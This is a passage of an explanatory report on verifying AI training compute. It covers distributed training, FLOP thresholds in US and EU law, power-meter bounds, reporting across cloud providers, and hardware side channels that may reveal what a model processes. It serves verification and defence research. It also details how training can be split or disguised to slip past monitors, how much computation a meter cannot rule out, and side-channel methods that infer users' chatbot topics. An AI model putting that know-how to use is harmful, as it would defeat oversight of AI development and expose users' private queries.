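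*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies' runs from community projects, but notes that large companies may still train across several sites. One reason is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first. Nvidia has already trained its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it achieved in a single data centre.

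### Bandwidth as a sign of frontier training

In 2024, Heim and colleagues could reasonably expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips on one fast network. A company with nothing to hide will probably still prefer such a network, so heavy, regular traffic among that many chips remains a useful reason to look more closely. But a lack of heavy traffic between data centres is now much weaker evidence that they are not training a model together.

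This matters most under a treaty that bans large training runs. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to distribute their work over many sites, and warn that a verifier may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites, with H200s each running at 400 trillion FLOP per second, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Nobody has publicly demonstrated low-communication training at that scale, and the run might take considerably longer because of lost efficiency.

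A verifier with access to the sites would have a better chance of noticing the training. DiLoCo reduces communication between learners, but the chips within each learner still exchange gradients at every step. If a site's 5,000 chips formed one learner, its switches would carry this traffic even if the cable leaving the building carried very little. An operator could avoid this by making every machine a separate learner. With eight chips per machine, that would mean 625 learners per site and 12,500 in total, while Google tested no more than 16.

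## Measuring how much computation was done

A developer who spreads a training run over many sites can reduce the traffic between them, but the run still needs at least as many operations as it would at one site. Several laws use the number of operations to decide which models to regulate.

### Thresholds in law

A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H200s.

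Two states have since adopted the larger number. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which a regulator can check in a company's accounts.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the developer's resulting duties: to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber attack.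 These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Lawmakers chose the amount of computation as the measure for thresholds partly because developers can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator still has time to act. More computation also costs more, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million.

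### Estimating the total

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for training language models.

The customer from the first section rents a thousand H200s for three weeks. Each chip can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and three weeks is about 1.81 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is 1,000 × 989 trillion × 1.81 million × 0.4, or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 7% of the EU threshold and less than 1% of the American ones.

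The provider knows the number and type of chips and the rental time from its billing records, and it can look up the chips' peak speed. It doesn't know the utilisation or the number format, and an H200 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The true total could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP (20% utilisation, 16-bit) to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP (100% utilisation, 8-bit). Even the highest figure is below 10^25, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that this customer did not cross any of the thresholds during the rental.

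Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. Those figures multiply to about 1.6 × 10^26, so 38,000 chips would be enough.

For customers that large, a provider could replace the assumed utilisation with readings from performance counters, memory traffic or the network. The resulting count may still cover several jobs. Erben and colleagues note that when two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of it each one uses. They suggest calculating the total as if all the work had used the smallest number format when the programs use different ones. This may overstate the computation but is unlikely to miss a large run.

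#### A second estimate from the developer

A developer can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the weights active for each token.

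Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them. Honest estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and a difference of more than a factor of ten would suggest that something is wrong. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July include an annex on both methods. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, estimates must be accurate to within 30%.

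A regulator would struggle to enforce that margin. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 8 × 10^24, the model would be exempt from the presumption, yet two honest estimates often differ by more than that. A dishonest developer could also make its two figures agree, since it supplies both. Records from an independent cloud provider would be a better check, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to obtain those records.

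#### Which operations count

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but developers can reasonably disagree about what that includes. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to changing the model's weights, including inference built into the training process. They would exclude computation used to generate synthetic training data, which a developer can reuse for other models. But a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before release, which suggests that it should count.

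Merging models also complicates the count. A developer might train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, then combine them into one mixture of experts. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's share, here 10^25, because they expect merging to reuse existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide computation, and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens.

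A company that modifies somebody else's model may also take on a developer's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model is already in the systemic-risk category, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

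Each exception in a definition makes it harder for an outsider to check. Chip-hours include everything the chips did, so a provider cannot use them to subtract the computation spent generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques, even safety training, which is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

### What a power meter can establish

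Erben and colleagues suggest energy use as a further check on a developer's figures. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation a developer could hide from a verifier with its own power meter.

The analysis assumes that the meter is perfectly accurate, that the operator cannot tamper with it, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the number format the operator claimed. The remaining question is how much other work the same chip might have done during that time.

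The energy that the chip uses has two parts:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The overhead is the energy that goes into everything except calculation, such as cooling and keeping an idle chip switched on.

A verifier can't count operations just by subtracting the overhead from the total energy used and dividing by a fixed energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that it differed by a factor of 13.5 between the least energy-intensive number format (8-bit integers) and the most energy-intensive (32-bit floating-point numbers). It also varied by almost a factor of two depending on the values being processed, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and some values make more of them switch. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip adjusts as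 it runs. The researchers couldn't control the voltage in their experiments, but they estimated from physics that it could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

The same meter reading could therefore come from a small number of expensive operations or a much larger number of cheap ones.

#### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of undeclared work that a meter cannot rule out. β depends on the quantities below, shown with their values for an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

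| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| h | Share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | 0 to 1 |
| r_high | Most energy that a declared operation might take | 2.19 pJ |
| r_low | Least energy that a declared operation might take | 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | Least energy that an undeclared operation might take | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP | Difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead | 41.2 watts |
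| F | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| s | (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden | 2.14 |
| b | ΔP ÷ (r_hidden × F) | 0.26 |
| γ | Peak speed in the undeclared format ÷ F | 2 |

Energy sets one limit on undeclared work. An honest operator might have used as much as r_high per declared operation, plus the highest overhead, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that total. But the declared work might have used only r_low per operation, with the lowest overhead. Dividing the difference between these two totals by r_hidden gives the largest number of undeclared operations that the unexplained energy could have powered. As a share of the chip's capacity, this is sh + b. The term sh grows with the amount of declared work, because uncertainty about each operation adds up. The term b comes from uncertainty about the overhead and remains even if the operator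 declares no work.

Time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. The undeclared work might use a format that runs γ times as fast, so the chip has time for at most (1 − h)γ. Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

The unit of β is one machine's capacity, the number of operations the chip could perform in the declared format if it ran at full speed for the whole period.

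As h rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so β is largest where they meet. Setting sh + b equal to (1 − h)γ gives h = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and putting this back into either limit gives the worst case:

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)

With the A100's values, β* is 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2), or 1.16, at h = 0.42. If an operator declares work that took up 42% of a chip's capacity, the meter cannot rule out that the chip also performed undeclared operations, numbering up to 1.16 times what it could have done in the whole period at the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers.

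Kimpson and colleagues do not think anyone could train a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers. If the undeclared work has to use 16-bit numbers, the bound is 0.66.

According to the formula, the meter is least informative about chips that are partly busy. The bound is 0.26 for a chip that the operator says is idle (h = 0), and 0 for a chip whose declared work fills its capacity, because no time is left for anything else.

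#### How realistic the worst case is

The 1.16 figure assumes that the declared operations, the undeclared operations and the overhead all used as little energy as possible at the same time, which may not be achievable on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated 0.41 in an experiment. The true worst case on an A100, for a verifier who has only the meter and the declared format, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

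Running at full speed for 90 days, 10,000 A100s could perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the results for one chip held for all of them, a meter could not rule out about 10^25 undeclared operations at 0.41 and 2.8 × 10^25 at 1.16, compared with the EU threshold of 10^25.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to a whole data centre. They took their readings from the chip's own sensor. A meter on the power supply would probably give a less accurate estimate, because it would also pick up cooling and losses in electrical conversion, making the overhead more uncertain. However, they used only the total energy. A record of how the power changed over time might rule out some explanations that are consistent with the total.

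#### Lowering the bound with other knowledge

A verifier who reruns the declared work on its own chips can measure the energy per operation, instead of allowing for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. This lowers the bound to 0.34 if the measurement is within about 0.05 pJ of the true value for the operator's chips. That accuracy seems reasonable for chips of the same type, since measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2–3%. For different types, Kimpson and colleagues consider a gap of 0.2 pJ, which would give a bound of about 0.54.

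The verifier would also need to know what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, because the voltage depends on it. Without that knowledge, the bound stays at about 1, and rerunning the work achieves very little. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it, since circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency.

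The next reduction, to 0.071, depends on what the undeclared work is. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from a chip multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but is useless. Kimpson and colleagues also measured part of a real language model processing real text in a mostly 8-bit format, and found that it used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. If undeclared work uses at least that much, the same unexplained energy is enough for at most about a fifth as many operations. They tested only two configurations and warn that other useful work might use less energy per operation.

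Finally, the verifier can assume that the chip's overhead was that of a machine with a program and its data already loaded, rather than one just switched on. This narrows the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly through a channel it trusted, the bound would fall to 0.030.

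Each figure depends on all the assumptions before it, so the 0.059 figure requires a clock reading that nobody can yet obtain. Power measurement is much more useful as part of an inspection than as a substitute for one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a verifier might use a figure like this. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. The verifier would check the entries, then work out whether the unaccounted-for time was enough for a forbidden training run. At 0.059, the 10,000 A100s above would leave about 1.4 × 10^24 operations unexplained in 90 days. That is far below 10^26, but seventy such sites together could reach it.

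### Adding up work from several providers

Structuring means splitting a training run among cloud providers to stay under a compute threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers catch it by identifying their large customers and reporting big jobs to each other or to a regulator, who would add up each customer's compute. The reports could use a code for each customer instead of a name.

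Providers would report jobs well below the legal limit, because several small jobs may belong to one large run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest that reporting start at 10^24. Providers would also report jobs that run unusually fast or have very fast connections between machines. The regulator would add together a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.

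The regulator would check the combined speed of a customer's chips as well as the total computation they had done. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer who took more than three or four years to train a frontier model would be overtaken by its competitors. They would therefore inspect any customer with enough speed to reach the threshold sooner than that. Reaching 10^26 operations in three and a half years takes about 900 H200s at full speed, so the customer with a thousand H200s would qualify for inspection from the first day, before it had done enough computation to break a rule.

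Many companies that only serve users would also be flagged. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few customers to be this large and consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. That was easier to justify when few customers used a thousand AI chips. To avoid inspecting every large chatbot service, the regulator will need providers to distinguish training from inference.

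Adding up a customer's computation also requires providers to recognise the same customer under different names and to share information across borders. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes parallel splitting as hard to detect without such sharing. A verifier could avoid the problem of names by treating all of a country's customers as one, as Scher and Thiergart advise for treaties. But the combined total would exceed almost any threshold, so the verifier would still have to determine what the computation was for.

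Seferis and Fist say their method fails in one case, when parallel jobs exchange almost no data. They thought the low-communication methods available at the time would still be noticeable at frontier scale, because even a thousandth of the usual traffic is a lot and arrives at regular intervals. The newer methods described in the previous section spread that traffic out, so regular timing is now a less reliable clue.

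Cloud records also don't cover companies that own their chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that owners register any cluster above a certain speed or total memory, in addition to the rules that apply to models. Memory is a sensible second measure because a slow cluster with enough memory can still hold a large model.

### Why the same number means less each year

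A threshold is only useful for safety if models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. That was a fair assumption when developers improved their models mainly by using more computation to train them. But developers also find better algorithms and data, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that it falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, training an equally able one three years later would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU threshold.

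The estimate of the rate is rough, though the direction is much less doubtful. Erben and colleagues point out that testing algorithmic progress at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

To catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this would affect treaty enforcement. Monitoring known chips would become more expensive but would still work, because inspectors check each chip individually. Finding hidden chips would become impossible first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s, a tenth as many, could perform 3.7 × 10^24 operations in about three and a half months at 40% utilisation.

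Other sources of information also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities containing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a government could find more, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

Erben and colleagues would instead raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only the ten or twenty most advanced models. They estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. Their forecasts of how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the upper end would overwhelm any regulator. However, a rising threshold would exempt new models as capable as those that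 worried regulators a few years earlier. Erben and colleagues would leave these to other rules.

#### Computation after training

Raising or lowering the threshold does not help when developers improve a model without much more training. A reasoning model can often solve a harder problem if it generates more text before answering. This uses more computation per answer but does not change the amount used in training. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

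Changing a finished model with little extra compute causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep making old models much more capable with small amounts of extra training. They saw no sign of this in 2025. But a model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Seferis and Fist note that researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from models whose weights anyone can download. The modified model may give help that the original would refuse, and the additional computation is far too small to matter to any threshold.

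Counting inference as well as training would not solve this. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token, so it would reach 10^26 FLOP after 500 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot could reach that total by answering ordinary questions, while someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few thousand tokens.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can place a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities and impact. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in that category.

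## Whether the subject of the data shows in the computation

A compute threshold does not distinguish a model trained on protein data from one trained on poetry if both used the same number of operations. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know what the data are about. There is a good argument that the chips' behaviour cannot reveal this for the simplest kind of language model. Several experiments have found exceptions, though mostly in conditions unlike those in a data centre.

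### Two libraries, one computation

Suppose one company fine-tunes the 7-billion-weight model from earlier sections on 100,000 scientific papers about vaccines, and another fine-tunes a copy on 100,000 papers about toxins. Every paper is 10,000 tokens long, so each company trains on a billion tokens. Both use eight H200s, and each chip processes 32,768 tokens per step. Each run takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP over about 3,800 steps and lasts a little over three and a half hours.

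The model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. When a chip reaches the token for "toxin", it looks up the list of 4,096 numbers that represents that token, then multiplies it by the same tables of weights, in the same order, as it would for "vaccine". Both companies use the same table sizes, number of tokens per batch and number format, which determine the sequence of operations. They also need the same amount of memory, exchange the same volume of gradients and run their optimiser updates with the same timing.

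This argument relies on four assumptions that are each at least partly false: that a chip uses the same time and energy whatever numbers it multiplies, that fetching one token from memory looks like fetching any other, that every token passes through the same weights, and that the subject does not affect the amount of text. Most of the researchers who showed this were studying how an attacker might spy on users, so their experiments don't directly test what a verifier could do.

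### The numbers being multiplied

The two companies' chips perform the same operations on different numbers, and some numbers take more energy to process than others. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with six kinds of numbers. All zeros took the least energy. Numbers that alternated between two patterns, chosen so that every bit (binary digit) flipped from one number to the next, took the most, typically 1.88 times as much per operation as zeros in the same number format.

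Real text is unlikely to produce anything like that range. Two of the six kinds were random numbers, one of them chosen to imitate the data inside a working model. Processing either took about as much energy as processing the pattern designed to flip every bit. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that a chip's power depends less on the values in a matrix than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. The numbers for vaccine papers and toxin papers would both change irregularly, so processing them should take similar amounts of energy.

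The numbers being multiplied can also affect speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on training software, describes how its developers discovered this by accident. One of two methods they were comparing seemed faster until they noticed that it was multiplying whatever was already in the chip's memory instead of realistic weights. They then timed one kind of multiplication on a B300, a recent Nvidia chip. It took 39% less time when the weights were all zero, while switching between two kinds of random weights changed the time by less than 5%. These percentages are rough because they come from a single run with five timed repetitions.

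These experiments used artificial numbers, not texts on different subjects. But someone with a sensor close enough to the processor can identify individual words. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe directly over the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a dense Llama model with a billion weights. To choose each token, this model multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers, which summarises the text so far, by a table with a row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The list changes with the text, although the operation stays the same.

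The team made about 120,000 recordings of the model producing one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". A classifier trained on most of the recordings identified the word in the rest 97.2% of the time. Another method estimated the 2,048 numbers and used them to rank the whole vocabulary. For words absent from its training data, it ranked the right token among the top 100 in 67% of cases.

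So fixed operations do not guarantee secrecy, even for a dense model. But the researchers tested with one user, a fixed clock speed and an electronic signal marking the start of the relevant calculation. They did not test GPUs, and expected GPUs' higher clock speeds and parallel calculation to make an attack harder. A data-centre chip also processes many users' tokens in the same multiplication. A current probe on its power cable would pick up the combined activity of the whole chip, and so would reveal much less than a probe over a small processor working on one word.

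### Looking up words

Even a dense model reads from a different place in memory for each distinct token when it looks up the numbers that represent that token. *TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) used this to tell whether a text resembled a model's training data.

A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, gives each token a number that determines where the model stores its entry. Common words tend to get low numbers and rare words high ones. In the paper's example, a model trained before 2022 might store "China" and "virus" less than a megabyte apart, but "Kyiv" and "invasion" almost 29 megabytes apart. A processor keeps a short list of recently used memory locations and has to search for any others. Unfamiliar text therefore causes more searches, because its entries are more spread out. In one test, the difference was about 20 searches in a calculation of 52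 million clock cycles. This was too small to affect the total time noticeably, but performance counters recorded it.

Most of the tests compared real film reviews with random tokens. A harder test compared material from a US database of health research with emails from the energy company Enron, so both texts were real. The paper reports 98% accuracy for this comparison, but its results for models with 4 to 29 million weights range from 67% to 80%, and it reports that errors on pairs of real texts remained higher at every model size. The tokeniser in these tests had also been trained on one of the two collections, which probably made them easier to distinguish.

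Papers about vaccines and papers about toxins would be much harder to separate than research and office emails, because they share most of their vocabulary. Kalyanapu and colleagues say that the processor responds to the arrangement of entries in memory, not to the text's meaning. A harmless article in a language rare in the tokeniser's training data might look more unusual than a recipe for a poison in plain English.

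The method also requires privileged access to hundreds of performance counters on an ordinary processor, with one core reserved for the test. Kalyanapu and colleagues intended it for auditors who run someone else's model on their own machines, for example to look for signs of copyrighted training data. The largest model they tested had 2.8 billion weights, and they note that GPUs have far fewer counters.

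*SLAC* (2026) exploits the same lookups on Apple computers, where the main processor and the GPU share a cache, a small store of recently used data. A spying program on the main processor monitors which parts of the cache the GPU uses and tries to infer which of 1,000 diseases or 100 stocks the user has asked about. The program has to run on the user's machine. On a chip serving hundreds of people, their lookups would be mixed.

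### Which experts the model chooses

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few blocks of weights, called experts, so the assumption that every token passes through the same weights is false for them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much these selections reveal about the text, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

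At each of its 24 layers, the model sends a token to 4 of 32 experts, and there are 35,960 ways to choose them. If every combination were equally likely and the layers were independent, the choices for one token would carry 363 bits of information. Some combinations are more common than others, which brings the total down to 206 bits at most, and correlations between layers reduce it further. But picking out one token from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the choices still carry far more information than needed.

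Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens for which they had both the text and the experts chosen. Given only the experts chosen for new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%. Both decoders require a complete list of the experts chosen, which the researchers took from the software, not from hardware measurements.

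Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, tried to infer a model's inputs and responses from the hardware it runs on. Their methods need access to a GPU's performance counters or a spying program that shares a processor with the model. They report inferring patients' private inputs in healthcare records with 99.8% success and reconstructing 92.8% of a model's responses, but they tested the complete attack on a single workstation.

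While a model reads a prompt, Ding and colleagues can observe how many tokens each expert receives, but not which ones. They used software logs from DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts across its layers, to check whether these totals vary with the subject. The totals for 353 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 did between liver cancer and colon cancer. The difference between vaccine and toxin papers may be more like that between the two cancers, but even 85 experts could be enough to tell the subjects apart.

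#### One conversation or a whole training run

Mixing many users' tokens would hinder a search for a dangerous conversation much more than a search for a specialised training run. Suppose an expert receives 10% of the tokens in toxin papers and 9% of the tokens in other texts. In a training batch of 32,768 tokens, all from toxin papers, the expert would receive about 330 more tokens than in a batch of other texts. If tokens were independent, random variation would typically be about 50 tokens, so the difference would stand out. But if a chatbot server processed a batch of the same size from 256 equally long conversations, and only one was about toxins, the expert would receive about one extra token.

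In principle, a verifier might distinguish the two companies' training runs if their models used a mixture of experts. It would need reference runs of the same model and a way to measure how many tokens each expert received. Neither Nuriyev and Kulp nor Ding and colleagues tested this on a cluster. Developers usually train these models to spread tokens fairly evenly among experts, which reduces the differences between runs.

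Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that when experts are on different chips, an observer may only need to see which chips are active. Traffic between the chips could also show where tokens are going. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes placing each set of experts on eight chips in one machine, because this traffic is frequent and irregular. A provider's network switches would then have no record of it.

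### The length and timing of an answer

The vaccine and toxin companies had exactly the same amount of text, but a chatbot's answers vary in length and wording. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that these differences can reveal the subject of a conversation despite encryption. Many chatbots send an answer token by token as they generate it. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the size of each packet of data, so longer tokens still make larger packets.

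Two Microsoft researchers tested 28 commercially available models. They asked each one whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings and up to 100 times per wording, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only the size and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on wordings absent from the training data. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, the best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models.

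Unlike the other experiments, this one used commercial services, which normally handle many users at once. The service sends each user a separate reply, so batching does not mix the evidence. The observer must be able to see the user's connection, as an internet provider or the operator of a public wireless network can. A cloud provider could see the same packets leaving its data centre.

It is less clear how well the method would find a rare topic. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer of any of 17 models could find 5–20% of those conversations without any false alarms. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test. When they required the classifier to find half of the conversations, the estimated share of alarms that were correct fell from 100% to 10.5% for four models. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated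 questions would account for that fall. A test this small can't show that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, and the researchers advise interpreting the results conservatively.

Packet timing would not help a verifier find the company training on toxin papers, because a training run sends no replies to users. Somebody running a model on rented chips could also easily avoid detection by having the model send each answer all at once. Finally, the classifier recognises the topic of a question but not the user's purpose, and most people who ask whether money laundering is legal are presumably not planning to do it.

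### How biological models differ

A verifier might have more success looking for a specialised type of model than trying to identify the subject of the data. Protein and DNA models are obvious ones to look for, since someone could use them to help design a biological weapon, and some of them compute differently from chatbots.

Protein and DNA models can differ from language models in the size of their vocabulary. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and DNA has four letters. Many protein models have the same kinds of layers as a language model but need only a few dozen tokens. In the Llama model that Alhalawani and colleagues tested, the table used to score possible next tokens has 263 million weights (2,048 × 128,256), about a fifth of the whole model. A protein model with the same design and 33 tokens would need fewer than 70,000 weights for this table. A verifier with detailed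 performance counters could notice that the large final multiplication was missing.

Sequence length can also be distinctive. A typical protein has a few hundred amino acids, while Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, can process a million DNA letters at once. Comparing every letter with every other would take enormous computation, so Evo 2 mostly uses convolutions, which combine the values at different positions according to a learned pattern. Its operations should therefore differ from those of a standard language model.

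Programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure are even more unusual. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. If one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. To keep its predictions consistent, the program updates each pair using every third amino acid. A protein with 500 amino acids has 250,000 pairs and 125 million combinations of three. Doubling the protein's length multiplies this part of the computation by eight. AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million weights, so it performs far more computation per weight than a language model of the same size.

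A classifier could plausibly learn to recognise these patterns, but the only AI models Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were language models, so their results do not show how well this would work. The patterns come from sequence length and protein geometry, which harmful and harmless proteins have in common. Scientists designing an antidote often model the toxin, and vaccine developers study the same viral proteins that a weapons programme might. A verifier who found a structure prediction job would therefore know whom to ask about their work, but not whether the work was harmful.

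Evo 2 is a real version of the vaccine and toxin example. As a precaution, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. If they had replaced some of the bacterial DNA with the same amount of this viral DNA, training would have involved the same sequence of operations.

Not all dangerous work in biology uses a biological model. Somebody could ask an ordinary chatbot for advice about a pathogen, or train a standard language model on protein sequences written as text. Neither would produce the distinctive patterns of AlphaFold or Evo 2.

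### A threshold that depends on the data

The revoked US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A verifier would have had to know what the data were to enforce it.

A thousand H200s, each running at 400 trillion FLOP per second, would reach 10^23 FLOP in less than three days, so the customer who rented that many for three weeks could have exceeded this threshold sevenfold while staying far below the general one. Whether the customer had to report the work therefore depended on whether the tokens were mostly amino acids and DNA or mostly words, which the provider could not tell from its bills. If 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, as Erben and colleagues' figure suggests, 10^23 costs about $70,000, and too many customers could afford that for a provider to assume each was training a biological model.

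Leading biological models have fallen on both sides of the order's biological threshold. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which transformed the study of protein structure, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, only 3% of the threshold. The largest version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, took about 10^24. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At 6 FLOP per weight and letter, that took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the 10^26 in the California and New York laws.

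Training the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion weights, on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA took almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. An outside estimate could easily have wrongly placed it above or below the 10^23 threshold, even if the estimator knew exactly what data was used.

The word "mainly" also created a gap. A general model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on data that was one-tenth biological sequences would have used 4 × 10^24 FLOP on biology, more than it took to train Evo 2. The model would have been below the general threshold, and the biological threshold would not have applied to it.

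#### Fine-tuning in an hour

A developer who starts with a published model needs far less computation. Fine-tuning all the weights of the smaller Evo 2 on 30 million letters of DNA would take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the biological threshold. One H200 could do this in less than an hour, and the three-week rental provides about 500,000 chip-hours.

A verifier would need to record the right chip during the right hour, and might also have to recognise training that the operator had disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a disguise that alternates short LoRA updates with unnecessary inference. When trained on other disguises but not this one, their classifier detected it in 48–88% of recordings. Adding a rule that detects the brief, deep dip in power during an optimiser update raised the rate to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it would not flag any of their recordings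 of genuine inference, but those recordings covered a narrow range of workloads on one chip.

Even if the rule worked equally well everywhere, it would detect every kind of fine-tuning. Companies fine-tune models to answer customers' questions, summarise contracts and design enzymes for washing powder. Monitoring every chip continuously would produce a long list of fine-tuning jobs without showing which, if any, involved a dangerous virus.

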